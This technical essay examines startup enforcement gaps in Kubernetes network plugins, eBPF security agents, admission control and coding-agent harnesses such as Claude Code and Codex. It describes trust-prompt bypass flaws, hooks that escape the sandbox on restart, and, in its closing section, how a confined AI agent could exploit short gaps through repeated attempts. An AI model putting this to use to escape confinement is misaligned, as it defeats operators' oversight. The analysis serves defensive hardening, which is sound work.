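According to AWS's *Restrict Pod network traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, Amazon's plugin runs by default in standard mode, in which it configures a pod's network rules in parallel with setting up the pod. Until the rules are configured, the pod can send and receive any traffic. This happens with every new pod, so even a deny-all policy created in advance does not prevent it.

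Users and maintainers argued over this behaviour in issue 271 of the aws-network-policy-agent project. The user kervrosales (2024) opened the issue, *Network Policy Not Enforced on Initial Creation*, to report a policy that took effect only after it was deleted and recreated. Restarting the pods did not help, so that fault probably had a different cause, but the discussion soon turned to startup.

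The maintainers explained that the plugin cannot begin applying rules until the pod has an IP address and a working network interface. In three separate comments, they estimated the resulting gap at one to two seconds, up to two or three seconds depending on the cluster's load, and usually one to three seconds. The thread contains no systematic measurement.

One user, samox73, quoted the Kubernetes requirement, objected that Amazon's implementation departed from it, and considered this a high risk, especially for workloads that nobody can scan for security problems. Another user, jan-g, pointed out that a program could steal cloud credentials during the gap and that closing its connections afterwards would not undo the theft.

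The maintainers recommended a setting that records each pod's IP address in an annotation on the pod. They expected it to cut the gap to less than a second in most cases. One user said it seemed to solve the problem. Another saw an improvement of perhaps one second and still waited seven to nine seconds in total before small containers were reachable. Even the shorter gap the maintainers expected would leave time for many requests to a nearby service.

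### Connections opened before the rules

In Kubernetes, each network plugin determines whether a policy change affects connections that are already open. In the 2024 discussion, Amazon's maintainers said enforcement would terminate any connection opened during the gap.

AWS's plugin documentation, *amazon vpc cni k8s*, now describes a narrower effect. Replies to packets that the pod sent during the gap always get through, but the plugin checks the pod's next outgoing packet against the rules. The difference may be due to a bug fix in version 1.2.0 of the agent, which applies to pods created after the upgrade. Earlier versions could drop replies to a newly started pod, which broke legitimate connections.

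A program that sends a single request before the rules arrive can still receive the reply afterward. A longer exchange stops when the program next needs to send something the rules forbid. A large download over TCP would presumably stall too, because the pod has to keep sending acknowledgments. Anything the program sent before the rules took effect has already left the pod.

Calico, a network plugin from Tigera, generally checks only the first packet of an allowed connection, according to *Connection tracking* in Tigera's documentation for version 3.28. The kernel keeps a record of the connection and passes later packets without another check, even if an administrator has since forbidden that traffic. It typically deletes the record after about a minute without packets, so a busy connection can continue indefinitely unless an administrator deletes the record. Similarly, files opened before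 Landlock rules apply remain usable.

### Strict mode and deleted policies

Amazon's alternative, strict mode, delays a pod's creation until the plugin has either blocked all the pod's traffic or applied its current rules. The maintainers said that the first pod of a deployment (a set of interchangeable pods) usually starts with all traffic blocked. Later pods start with the rules already in place. The first pod's block usually lasts one to three seconds, about as long as the open period in standard mode.

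When an administrator deleted a pod's policies in strict mode, the plugin originally allowed all traffic instead of blocking it again. AWS re:Post reports that version 1.19.3 of the VPC CNI fixed this. Before the fix, deleting a policy and recreating it, as kervrosales had done to make one work, would have opened the pod to all traffic between the two steps. The opening was temporary because, unlike a restored AppArmor profile, restored packet rules apply to programs that are already running.

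Some pods never get rules. According to AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies*, the plugin cannot apply policies to standalone pods, which have no Deployment or other object recorded as their owner. A platform that directly creates a pod for each agent task could be creating standalone pods. In standard mode, such a pod might have unrestricted network access for as long as it runs, even if a policy in its namespace appears to cover it.

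### How Cilium treats a pod it cannot identify

Cilium, another widely used plugin, gives each pod an identity based on its labels and uses that identity to select the pod's rules. According to Cilium's *Endpoint Lifecycle*, Cilium gives a pod a temporary identity called "init" if the labels are not yet known, for example because the Kubernetes API server is unavailable. Cilium replaces this identity once it has the labels.

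If the administrator has set a rule that selects the init identity for outgoing traffic, Cilium drops any outgoing traffic from such a pod that the rule does not allow. It treats incoming traffic the same way. Without such a rule, Cilium allows all traffic if the cluster's general enforcement mode is "default" or "never", and otherwise drops it all.

A cluster that uses the default mode and has no rule for init pods therefore fails open when the API server is down, when administrators may already be busy with the outage. Adding one rule for init pods makes the cluster fail closed. The example rule in Cilium's documentation allows init pods only to accept connections from their host and look up domain names.

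According to AWS's *Configure Kubernetes Network Policies for hybrid nodes*, the default mode also allows all traffic to and from a fully identified pod until a policy selects it. A pod with the wrong labels can be as unrestricted as one with no labels yet.

Cilium has a separate identity, "unmanaged", for pods it does not control, such as those launched before an administrator installed it. Installing the plugin on a working cluster therefore does not bring every running pod under its rules, and an administrator would presumably have to recreate the older ones. Cilium can also run out of room in the kernel table that holds a pod's rules. An optional setting makes it block all the pod's traffic until the rules fit.

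### How Calico waits for a pod's rules

Calico can delay starting a pod's containers until the pod's network rules are ready. Tigera's *What is new in Calico 3.28* describes this option for clusters where pods are created and deleted quickly and applications may start before their networking is complete. The part of Calico that sets up a pod's network waits for a signal from Felix, Calico's agent on the node, that the rules are in the kernel.

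The wait has a time limit, set to ten seconds in the example in Tigera's *Configure the Calico CNI plugins*. When the limit expires, the containers start even if the rules are not ready. An administrator who needs a guarantee must therefore know how Calico handles traffic from a pod that has no rules yet.

Tigera describes the delay as a way to avoid errors, which suggests that such a pod usually has too little access. A user's listing of one node's packet rules in *Cant access pods in one of the worker Node* is consistent with this, because it includes a rule that drops traffic from any "Unknown interface". If other installations have the same rule, a pod that outlasts the time limit starts without a network. One listing is weak evidence, though, so an administrator who relies on this behaviour should test it.

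Restarting Felix does not remove the rules, because they stay in the kernel. According to Tigera's *Frequently asked questions*, Felix reads the kernel's current state when it starts, compares it with the intended state and corrects any differences. But old rules can also remain after a policy plugin is removed, so AWS recommends that administrators replace the nodes the plugin ran on.

### The cost of denying first

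Blocking traffic until the rules arrive protects the cluster, but it can break applications that expect a network as soon as they start. In issue 271, jan-g reported that strict mode seemed to affect two common services, external-dns and the cluster autoscaler. Each tries only once, at startup, to create a client for Amazon's services, and that attempt can fail while the network is blocked. The quoted error was about a missing region setting, so an administrator might check the configuration for a long time before suspecting the network.

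An application that retries its first connection avoids this problem. If administrators cannot change the application, they can use the init container that Kubernetes suggests, which waits before the application starts. Calico's delay has a similar effect without changing the pod, but it may slow every pod's start.

Strict mode also requires much more policy writing, because every pod needs a policy, including those that run the cluster's own services. CoreDNS, which looks up names for the other pods, needs rules that let them reach it, and their policies must allow the lookups. The Kubernetes documentation includes a similar warning about Kubernetes' own deny-all policies, which block name lookups unless another policy permits them. A pod that can reach a database but cannot look up its address will appear to have lost its connection to the database.

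samox73 expected the work to take several days for a large cluster. The maintainers replied that each namespace without restrictions would need only one policy, which allows all traffic. Pods in those namespaces would still start with their traffic blocked, so fragile applications could fail there too. At the time, the maintainers were considering an option to exempt whole namespaces from strict mode.

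Pods that share their node's network are exempt from Amazon's initial block. Some exemption is probably unavoidable, because the plugin's agent must reach the API server before it can give other pods their addresses. Kubernetes does not define how network policies apply to pods on the node's network, and most plugins treat their traffic as the node's own. Untrusted workloads should therefore not be able to request the node's network, and an admission policy can prevent them from doing so.

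Pods could also be assigned to a newly added node before its plugin is running. Kubernetes offers the Node Readiness Controller to prevent this. The node joins the cluster with a mark that keeps the scheduler from placing pods on it, a small program reports on the plugin's health, and the controller removes the mark once the plugin is ready. Pods on a node using Amazon's standard mode would still start with open networking, because the plugin can be healthy without having configured the next pod.

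## Security agents and admission policies that load late

Software that limits what a pod does with files and programs has to identify the pod first, as a network plugin does before filtering the pod's packets. Many clusters run a security agent (an ordinary monitoring program, not an AI agent) on every node to enforce these limits. It loads eBPF programs into the kernel, where they watch for particular operations and can block them. Those programs may have been running since the machine booted, but a rule written for certain pods cannot apply to a new container until the security agent has worked out which pod the container belongs to.

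Admission policies, which decide which pods may exist at all, can also arrive late.

### From a process to a pod

Tetragon is a security agent from the Cilium project. Each policy specifies a situation, such as a system call with certain argument values, and a response. According to Tetragon's *K8s Policy Filtering*, the most common response is to record an event, but a policy can also kill the process or make the operation fail. An administrator can limit a policy to one namespace, to pods with certain labels or to certain containers.

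Tetragon applies these conditions inside the kernel, without sending each event to an outside program and waiting for a decision. But the kernel has no record of pods, namespaces or labels. It does record each process's control group (cgroup), which it uses to limit memory and processor time, and each container normally has its own cgroup. The security agent therefore keeps a table in the kernel that links containers to policies, and it must add an entry for every new container.

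A security agent can get the Kubernetes labels by watching the API server, but the container does not wait for them to arrive. The kubelet tells the runtime to start the container, while the security agent receives information about the pod separately from the API server. If the container starts first, a policy meant for its pod does not yet match it. Tetragon's *Runtime Hooks* describes this delay as a particular concern for policies that enforce rules. A blocking policy that applies late may allow an irreversible action, which is more serious than a recording policy missing the first few events.

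### Making the runtime wait

Tetragon closes this enrollment window with an OCI hook. Before the container starts, the hook sends the container's cgroup, name and file location to the security agent over a local socket. The agent updates its table and replies, and the runtime then continues. An example log entry in Tetragon's *Configure Runtime Hooks* shows the exchange taking about 2 milliseconds. This is only one request on a test cluster, but it suggests the wait is short when the agent is healthy.

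The hook has to be in every container's configuration. Kubernetes clusters commonly use either CRI-O or containerd to manage containers, and both call a lower-level runtime such as runc to create them. CRI-O reads hooks from a directory. For containerd, Tetragon relies on the Node Resource Interface (NRI), which CNCF describes as a way for long-running plugins to take part in container lifecycle events. Tetragon's plugin uses NRI only to add the hook. Containerd has supported NRI since version 1.7 and enabled it by default since 2.0.

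If an NRI plugin subscribes to the CreateContainer event, the runtime calls it before the container starts and rejects the container if the plugin returns an error. This is enough for a plugin that only decides whether to allow a container, such as the one CNCF describes, which checks how an image was built and whether it has known exploitable vulnerabilities. An eBPF agent also needs the container's cgroup, which runc creates only after this event.

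A security agent that waits for NRI's later StartContainer event may still update its table too late, even though the cgroup exists by then. Containerd or CRI-O sends the event before the container's processes begin, but runc, a separate program, may start the user's program before the agent has finished the update. A createRuntime hook avoids this race because runc runs the hook itself, after creating the cgroup, and waits for it to finish. The hook can hold the container until the agent confirms that it is ready.

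During a learning phase, some security agents record the programs a container runs, and afterward they permit only those programs. If the container's first program starts before the agent has registered the container, the agent may never record it. The resulting rules would then be wrong however promptly they load, and could block the container's main program.

### Containers that were running first

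A hook runs only for containers created after it is installed, so a security agent added to a running cluster has to find the existing containers some other way.

KubeArmor, another security agent, runs on each node and restricts the behaviour of containers selected by their Kubernetes labels and similar data. It used to poll the runtime for new containers at intervals. According to *Leverage OCI Hooks for Container Events*, a contributor's report on replacing this method, each new container went unmonitored until the next poll. More frequent polling would have shortened the gap but used more processor time, often when there were no new containers. KubeArmor also needed access to the runtime's socket, which amounts to control over every container on the node.

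The replacement uses hooks, and much of its design is meant to keep messages in the right order. When the runtime creates KubeArmor's own container, the hook starts a background process that waits until KubeArmor is listening, then sends it a list of all existing containers, marked as older. KubeArmor accepts messages about new containers only after it has the full list. Otherwise, the message that a container had gone could arrive before the message that it existed, and KubeArmor might keep a record of a container that was no longer there.

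Registering an older container does not necessarily confine it. KubeArmor can enforce its rules through AppArmor, whose profiles take effect when a container is created, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-24*. Someone therefore has to restart any older container that lacks a profile. KubeArmor's other main method, BPF LSM, attaches eBPF programs to the kernel's LSM hooks. A KubeArmor maintainer recommended it to a user partly because it does not require KubeArmor to track AppArmor profiles and the annotations that request them. With BPF LSM, registration should be enough to apply the rules to an older container, though it cannot reverse what the container has already done.

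On containerd, KubeArmor's hook depends on an NRI plugin that the administrator has to set up. If that plugin crashes, containers created while it is down get no hook, so they start without waiting and KubeArmor isn't notified of them. The contributor left this problem to future work, along with measuring how long containers had gone unmonitored. The claim that hooks reduce the gap to zero is therefore based on the order of events and assumes that the plugin is running.

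When an NRI plugin connects, the runtime sends it a list of the containers already running. The image-checking plugin that CNCF describes uses this list after a restart to check those containers' images in the background. A security agent could use the same list to find containers it had missed, but only after they had started.

### When the security agent stops

The security agent can also crash or restart for an upgrade. Tetragon's *Persistent enforcement* describes an option that keeps its policies active in the kernel while the agent is not running. When the agent restarts, it moves the old policies aside and sets up the new ones before removing the old, so rules stay in force throughout, unlike in the AppArmor restarts that affected LXD.

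Tetragon receives no events during the outage, so the kernel may kill a process for breaking a rule without any record in Tetragon's log. New containers are a bigger problem, because a policy limited to pods with a certain label presumably does not cover a pod created while no agent is running to update the table.

If the agent does not respond, the hook can either report failure, which prevents the container from starting, or report success, which lets it start unregistered. In Tetragon's example log, the hook timed out after ten seconds.

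Failing closed for every container would create a deadlock, because Tetragon's agent runs in a container that could not start until the agent answered the hook. By default, when no agent answers, the hook therefore lets containers in Tetragon's own namespace start and blocks all others. Administrators can exempt more namespaces by exact name or by pattern.

These exemptions can be wider than they look. Tetragon's installation example puts the agent in kube-system, the namespace that usually holds a cluster's own services, so those services are exempt too. This may be what an administrator wants, since the cluster needs them to recover. Patterns match any part of a name unless the administrator anchors them, so an unanchored "dev", meant for development namespaces, would also exempt one called "devices". The hook logs each container it lets through without reaching the agent, so an administrator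 can check the log after an outage to see which containers started unregistered.

### The bootstrap gap in admission control

Admission policies take two main forms. One is an admission webhook, a separate server to which the API server sends requests for approval. The other is a rule that the API server evaluates itself, written in a small expression language called CEL. When administrators create either kind through the Kubernetes API, the cluster stores the definition in its database, etcd.

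According to Kubernetes' design proposal for file-based policies, the bootstrap gap lasts until the policy objects exist and the API server's admission controller has picked them up. The gap can recur if administrators reset etcd. If etcd is unavailable or corrupted, the policies may not load correctly.

Policies stored this way have another weakness, which the proposal calls the self-protection gap. The API server does not apply ordinary admission policies to changes to admission policies, because a faulty policy could block its own repair. A user with enough permissions can therefore delete a critical policy, and no other policy can prevent it.

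Administrators often use deployment tools that create policies automatically and restore any that go missing. These tools may shorten the gap, but according to the proposal they are not a full solution, because they work through the API and can act only once the API server is up. Kubernetes developers considered loading webhook configurations from files as early as April 2020 but did not merge an implementation until March 2026, after a new proposal had added CEL policies.

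### Policies loaded from disk

With Kubernetes' manifest-based admission control, an administrator puts policies in files on the machine that runs the API server. The server reads and validates them at startup and reports that it is ready only after they have all loaded. If any file is invalid, the server does not start. The developers chose this behavior because they considered failing early safer than running without the expected policies.

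Once it is running, the server watches the files and applies valid changes without a restart. If a new version is invalid, it logs the error and keeps the previous policies in force, which is reasonable. However, an invalid file left in the directory will stop the server the next time it restarts, which could be weeks later and in the middle of an outage.

A CEL policy has no effect without a binding, a second object that determines where it applies. The design proposal recommends keeping the two in one file so they always load together. Administrators should also write a changed file under a temporary name and then rename it, because the server might otherwise read it half-written.

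File-based policies cannot refer to anything in the Kubernetes API, because they have to work before the rest of the cluster does. For example, a policy cannot take its parameters from an object in the cluster. A webhook must have an ordinary web address, because the cluster's internal service network may not be available at startup, and it cannot use credentials fetched from the API.

Developers also cannot see these policies through the API, even when one blocks their request. The policy's name does appear in metrics and audit logs, with a reserved suffix that marks it as file-based. In a cluster with several API servers, each server reads its own files and nothing synchronises them. Until someone notices that one server lacks a file, that server may accept requests that the others would refuse. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's configuration to make such differences easier to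 detect.

These policies also address the self-protection gap, because an administrator can write one that forbids anyone from changing or deleting important policies stored in the API. This does not risk a permanent lockout, because the administrator can correct a mistake by editing the file.

Kubernetes' main example policy bans privileged containers everywhere except the kube-system namespace, where some of a cluster's own services may need those privileges. Anyone allowed to create pods in kube-system can avoid the ban. If the cluster also follows Tetragon's installation example, the pods they create there could also start while the Tetragon security agent is down. Administrators should guard permission to create pods in kube-system about as closely as root access to the nodes.

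### Status in the latest release

Kubernetes introduced the feature in version 1.36 as an alpha, off by default. It promoted the feature to beta in version 1.37, in August 2026 (Kubernetes, 2026), and its list of feature settings shows the feature on by default from that version. Version 1.37 is still the latest, since Kubernetes has scheduled 1.38 for 16 December.

The feature is on by default, but it can close the bootstrap gap only if an administrator supplies policy files and tells the API server where to find them. On a managed service, the provider runs the API server, so customers would presumably need the provider to offer the option of loading policy files.

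Before declaring the feature stable, the developers want two releases of stable use in production, feedback from at least two production users and no slowdown in API server startup. They aim to add less than a second to startup with a typical configuration of under 100 policies.

### When a webhook does not answer

When the API server loads a webhook's configuration from disk, it tries to call the webhook from the start, but the webhook may not be running. A setting on each webhook determines whether the API server then rejects requests the webhook cannot check ("Fail") or lets them through ("Ignore"). CNCF describes the choice during an outage as one between locking up the cluster and silently bypassing the check.

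A locked-up cluster can be hard to recover if the webhook runs inside it. CNCF cites a deadlock described in the documentation for OPA Gatekeeper, a widely used policy webhook. After someone deletes all of a cluster's nodes, a webhook that fails closed can prevent the nodes from recovering. The webhook's own pods presumably disappeared with the nodes, so nothing can approve the requests needed to bring the nodes back. Tetragon avoids a similar deadlock by exempting its own namespace.

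A webhook can also block a cluster's login and permission checks if the API server sends those checks to it for approval. Starting in Kubernetes 1.37, the API server by default no longer sends six types of authentication and authorization requests to webhooks. CEL policies already skipped them. Security tools that rely on webhooks to inspect these requests will stop receiving them after an upgrade unless the administrator turns the change off. The Kubernetes project plans to remove that option after three releases or 12 months.

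The design proposal suggests starting a new file-based webhook with "Ignore", so that a mistake does not block the whole cluster, and temporarily switching webhooks to "Ignore" to isolate a performance problem. Both are sensible, but an administrator may forget to switch back, and this would have no visible effect until the webhook failed. The API server counts the requests it lets through because a webhook did not answer, so an alert on that count would reveal the problem.

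A CEL policy avoids most of this trouble because the API server evaluates it without making a network call. A CEL policy loaded from disk is therefore more reliable for a simple baseline rule, such as the ban on privileged containers. Webhooks are still necessary for checks that need outside information, such as whether an image has a valid signature.

Administrators can choose to fail open in some parts of the cluster and closed in others. A namespace for pods that run an AI agent's commands can usually fail closed, since someone can retry a failed task later. The services that the cluster needs to recover may have to fail open, but that list is best kept short.

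Moving a check from the API server to the node makes it harder to avoid. Static pods, for example, start from files on the node, and the kubelet runs their containers even if the API server's admission checks reject the corresponding record. The plugin that CNCF describes checks these containers too, because the runtime calls it for every container. This protection depends on the node being secure, since an attacker with root access there could stop the plugin or disable NRI.

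The webhook dilemma also applies to the plugin, because it may have to fetch information about an image from the registry that stores it. If the registry is unreachable, the plugin by default logs a warning and lets the container start. A stricter setting blocks the container, so during a registry outage, new containers can start only if the plugin has a recent result for their image. After repeated failures, the plugin stops contacting that registry for a while to keep slow requests from piling up. During this pause, the default setting lets images the plugin has never checked run from that registry, even if the registry has recovered.

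## The startup of coding-agent software

A developer's own computer usually has no cluster to confine a coding agent, so the agent's harness sets up the confinement itself. While doing so, it may read files from the project the agent is about to work on. If the developer has just downloaded that project from a stranger, those files may be unreviewed.

### Steps before the first task

When a harness such as Claude Code or Codex starts, it reads its settings, checks whether the user trusts the current folder, starts any extra tools listed in the settings, and prepares a sandbox for later commands. The order of these steps varies between products and versions. The table shows where each step can bring in content the user has not approved.

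| Step | What the harness uses | What the project's authors may control |
|---|---|---|
| Read settings | Settings from the user, the employer and the project | The project's settings file |
| Decide on trust | A saved answer for this folder, or a new one from the user | Files that help identify the folder |
| Start hooks and tool servers | Commands and server lists in the settings | Any command or server in the project's settings |
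| Prepare the sandbox | Sandboxing programs, permitted paths and network domains | Extra permissions in the project's settings |

Hooks and MCP servers carry the most risk because they are programs. According to Anthropic, engineers check the list of MCP servers into source control with the project's other settings, so a downloaded project can include its own list. Claude Code runs local MCP servers, hooks and helper commands, such as the one that produces its status line, outside its sandbox with the user's full access. Some hooks run as soon as a session starts, before the model has requested anything.

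### Trust prompts

A harness can keep a stranger's project from running programs at startup by asking the user first. Claude Code asks when it first runs in a codebase and when it finds a new MCP server. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It also loads a project's settings only if the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

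When Codex launches in a folder under version control, it recommends letting the agent edit files and run commands there. For other folders, it recommends read-only access. Version control makes an agent's mistakes easier to undo, but it isn't evidence that the files are safe, since a malicious project can be under version control too.

A trust prompt protects the user only if the project cannot run code before the user answers and cannot affect whether the prompt appears. Anthropic has fixed flaws in Claude Code that violated each of these conditions.

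In Claude Code versions before 1.0.39, a project's code could run through plugins for the JavaScript package manager Yarn before the user accepted the prompt. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), the flaw affects only machines with Yarn 3.0 or later. Claude Code presumably called Yarn during startup, and Yarn loaded the project's plugins. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug in the prompt itself that also let project code run too early. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) rates its severity at 8.7 and lists 1.0.111 as the fixed version.

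Two flaws from 2026 could keep the prompt from appearing. One involved Claude Code's permission mode, which determines what it may do without asking. According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), Claude Code read this mode from settings files, including the project's own, before deciding whether to show the prompt. A malicious project could therefore suppress the prompt by setting a permissive mode. Version 2.1.53 fixed this.

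The other flaw affected versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83, and version 2.1.84 fixed it. Claude Code relied on a file in the repository to decide whether the user trusted the folder, but did not validate the file's contents. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that a malicious repository could pass as another folder that the user already trusted, and its hooks would then run immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path.

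All four flaws required the user to start Claude Code in a malicious project. This is only a modest obstacle, because developers often open unfamiliar code to find out what it does, and the prompt exists for that situation.

It is safer for the harness to decide whether to trust a project using only information from outside it, and to read the project's settings and start its programs only after the user accepts. OpenAI's documentation describes this order for Codex's project settings. As the Yarn flaw shows, the harness must also avoid running any other program that loads the project's code before the user accepts, which may happen even if the harness ignores the project's settings.

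A correctly timed prompt can still leave users unclear about what they are accepting. Claude Code once displayed the prompt "Do you trust the files in this folder?" According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, this did not properly explain that accepting would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic reworded the prompt.

Claude Code usually saves the user's answer for each directory, so the answer still applies after the contents change, for example when the user downloads a colleague's latest work. This resembles a TOCTOU race in which months can pass between check and use. The separate prompt for new MCP servers covers only part of what may have changed.

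When a script runs Claude Code non-interactively, the trust check is generally off, so whoever wrote the script has in effect decided to trust every project it will process. Such runs benefit most from confinement that does not depend on a user answering a prompt.

### Confining each command

Claude Code and Codex can run the model's shell commands in a sandbox while the harness stays outside it. The harness can then keep its login credentials and its connection to the model's provider without sharing either with every command. It can also apply different rules to different commands.

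Wang and Zheng note that wrapping each command in Sandlock requires no change to the agent's main loop. They also suggest using Sandlock in MCP servers, which could run each tool call in a separate sandbox with its own policy.

The weakness of this design is that it must trust the harness, an assumption Wang and Zheng state. Coding-agent harnesses fall well short of Anderson's standard for trusted code because they are large and change quickly. Anthropic's sandboxing documentation alone notes changes in more than a dozen versions of Claude Code.

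The harness also determines what happens when the sandbox is unavailable. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead, and administrators can enforce it across an organisation.

Failing open is much more dangerous for users who relied on the sandbox and so stopped Claude Code from asking before it runs each command. They should use the stricter setting, since otherwise a missing package could leave them with neither protection.

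The sandbox can also start with less than its full protection. On Linux, Claude Code requires bubblewrap, which builds the restricted file tree, and socat, which relays network traffic, but the seccomp filter that blocks local sockets is optional. Without the filter, a command may be able to reach a service outside the sandbox that has wider permissions. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, AppArmor's default policy stops bubblewrap from creating the user namespaces it needs, so users may have to add an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap before the sandbox will work.

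Claude Code may also run some commands outside a working sandbox. If a command fails in the sandbox, the model may ask to retry it outside. Depending on the permission mode, the user or a second model may review the request, or the retry may run without review. Users can turn off these retries, but commands they have listed as exceptions will still run outside the sandbox.

### Confining the harness from the start

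A separate launcher can confine the whole harness before it starts, so the project's settings, hooks and local tool servers are inside the boundary from the beginning. A malicious hook that runs before the trust prompt then has only the access the boundary allows. Anthropic's sandbox runtime is one such launcher, and Claude Code uses the same package to sandbox individual commands.

vetto, an open-source launcher that appeared in August 2026, is built around this order. It applies its rules before the agent's program begins and exits if it cannot establish the requested boundary. With an optional check, vetto first tries to read hidden files, write outside the permitted folders and connect to a service on the host. If any attempt succeeds, it refuses to start the agent. This tests the protection actually in force, so it could catch a failure that the settings alone would not reveal.

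vetto is still an early version with a single maintainer and no external security audit. Its documentation describes it as a hardening layer and advises against treating it as a trusted boundary. Failing closed also guarantees only the boundary that the platform supports. On macOS, vetto can restrict writing and network access but not reading, so an agent may start successfully while still able to read private files.

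An outer boundary usually has to let the harness reach its model over the network. On Linux systems with the necessary kernel features, vetto can permit selected domains. On macOS it can only turn the network off, which would presumably stop a harness that depends on a remote model.

A single boundary also gives the harness and its commands the same access. OpenAI warns that when a container is the only protection, a malicious project can steal anything available inside it, including Codex's credentials. It advises using this setup only with trusted repositories.

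Using both designs together addresses this problem, because the outer boundary covers startup and an inner sandbox keeps commands away from the harness's credentials. OpenAI's example container includes bubblewrap for this reason, but the inner sandbox works only if the container has certain privileges. In a container without them, Claude Code's sandbox fails unless the user enables a weaker version that exposes more information about other processes. Anthropic recommends this version only if the container already provides the necessary isolation.

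In Sandlock's other mode, the harness restricts itself after it loads. This covers the risky part of startup only if the harness restricts itself before running anything from the project.

An outer launcher also needs rules, some of which may come from the project. For example, vetto combines several layers of policy, including a file in the project folder. Users can require signatures so that vetto rejects unsigned or altered policy files.

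OpenAI's hosted version of Codex runs setup and the agent's work as separate phases in a container. During setup, the container can use the network to install dependencies and has access to any secrets the user configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent phase, which runs offline by default. The model therefore issues commands only after the secrets are gone, but software installed during setup may run before then.

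### Restarting after a session

Sandboxed commands can usually write to the project folder, where the harness also looks for settings when it next starts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox, which made a neighbouring settings file read-only but did not protect the main project settings file if that file was missing at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the missing file and add hooks to it. When the user restarted Claude Code, the hooks ran outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

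The flaw scored 8.8 for severity, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2. The restriction held throughout one session, but the flaw allowed an escape at the start of the next. After a restart, a harness should therefore treat every file the last session could have changed as unreviewed, even in a folder the user trusts.

A harness can reduce the problem by preventing commands from changing the files it will read later. Claude Code's sandbox now denies writes to its settings files, hooks and MCP server list, along with shell startup files and git hooks in the project. According to Anthropic, users cannot exempt individual files from this protection. They can turn off file isolation entirely, but not through a project's settings.

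On Linux, if a protected file does not exist yet, Claude Code places an empty read-only file at its path while a sandboxed command runs, then removes it. If something kills the session before this cleanup, the empty file remains, and later sessions cannot save settings there until the user deletes it. The leftover file grants no new access.

A list of protected files can more easily cover the harness's own startup than the startup of every other program on the machine. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that in July 2026 the company Pillar Security described cases in which an agent wrote files inside a sandbox and trusted programs outside it later acted on them.

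Reviewing changes before they reach the real project covers more of these cases. Sandlock can redirect a command's writes to a separate area, leaving the original files untouched. When the command finishes, the user can preview the changes, then keep or discard them. The user can therefore notice a new hook or altered startup file before any program outside the sandbox reads it. Wang and Zheng note that the method does not undo a command's effects over the network, such as sending data.

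A harness can also limit the authority of project files at the next startup. From version 2.1.285, if an administrator has disabled retries outside the sandbox, Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox. A stricter design would ask for the user's approval again whenever the contents of the startup files changed. Users would then see more prompts, especially in projects whose settings change often, and might start accepting them without reading them.

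Rebuilding a container may not remove everything from the last session. OpenAI's example container for Codex stores the harness's configuration and command history on persistent mounts, which survive a rebuild. Anyone who rebuilds the container because they suspect tampering also needs to check or reset those files.

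## How much a short gap matters when the confined process looks for it

A gap of a few milliseconds can be harmless in one system and serious in another. Its length usually matters less than whether code the agent chose runs during the gap, whether the gap recurs, and whether anyone notices failed attempts to exploit it.

### Whether the agent's code runs in time

A model cannot exploit a gap that closes before its first command runs, however capable it is, because it cannot make the command run before the harness starts it. For example, the model cannot use the 5 milliseconds that Sandlock adds to a command's start.

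This holds only if the gap leaves nothing behind, such as an open file descriptor or a credential that a hook copied. Anyone checking a system therefore needs to know both when the rules took effect and what the first command inherits.

Later commands are a harder case because processes from the first command may still be running when the harness starts a second. Those processes could interfere with a launcher that relies on file names, much as one container could interfere with runc's setup of another. A startup routine may also read data that the agent wrote. In the Claude Code flaw involving a missing settings file, for example, the code that created the file could have exited long before the restart that ran the file's hooks.

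A confined process may be able to use a gap in one deployment but not the same gap in another. If a platform creates a pod for each command, the command may start within the one or two seconds that Amazon's network plugin can take to apply the pod's network rules. If the pod must first load a harness and wait for the model to reply, the rules may be in place before the command starts.

### How repeated attempts add up

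Suppose the agent's code does run while the gap is open, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Attempts | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

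If making a gap ten times shorter also makes p ten times smaller, the agent needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, but these may not take long. A harness that wraps each command separately and launches 60 commands a minute goes through 1,000 startups in about 17 minutes and 10,000 in under three hours. Removing the gap makes p zero, so repeated attempts don't help.

A gap at machine boot recurs far less often, unless the agent can cause a reboot. A gap at harness startup recurs whenever the agent's software restarts. But even a gap that opens only once per run can open many times across an organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a set of OpenAI security tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. If each attempt had a success probability of p = 0.001 and 10,000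 agents each tried once, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

Attempts are also cheap. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could escape from containers with known weaknesses. Many of the original runs cost about a dollar each. The researchers later tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a much larger budget. It failed 14 times but solved every task at least once in five tries.

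### What changes when someone notices a failure

Now suppose that after each failed attempt, someone notices and ends the run with probability d. The agent succeeds on the first attempt with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but gets another attempt with the same odds. Its chance of ever succeeding, s, therefore satisfies s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s, which gives s = p/(p + d − pd).

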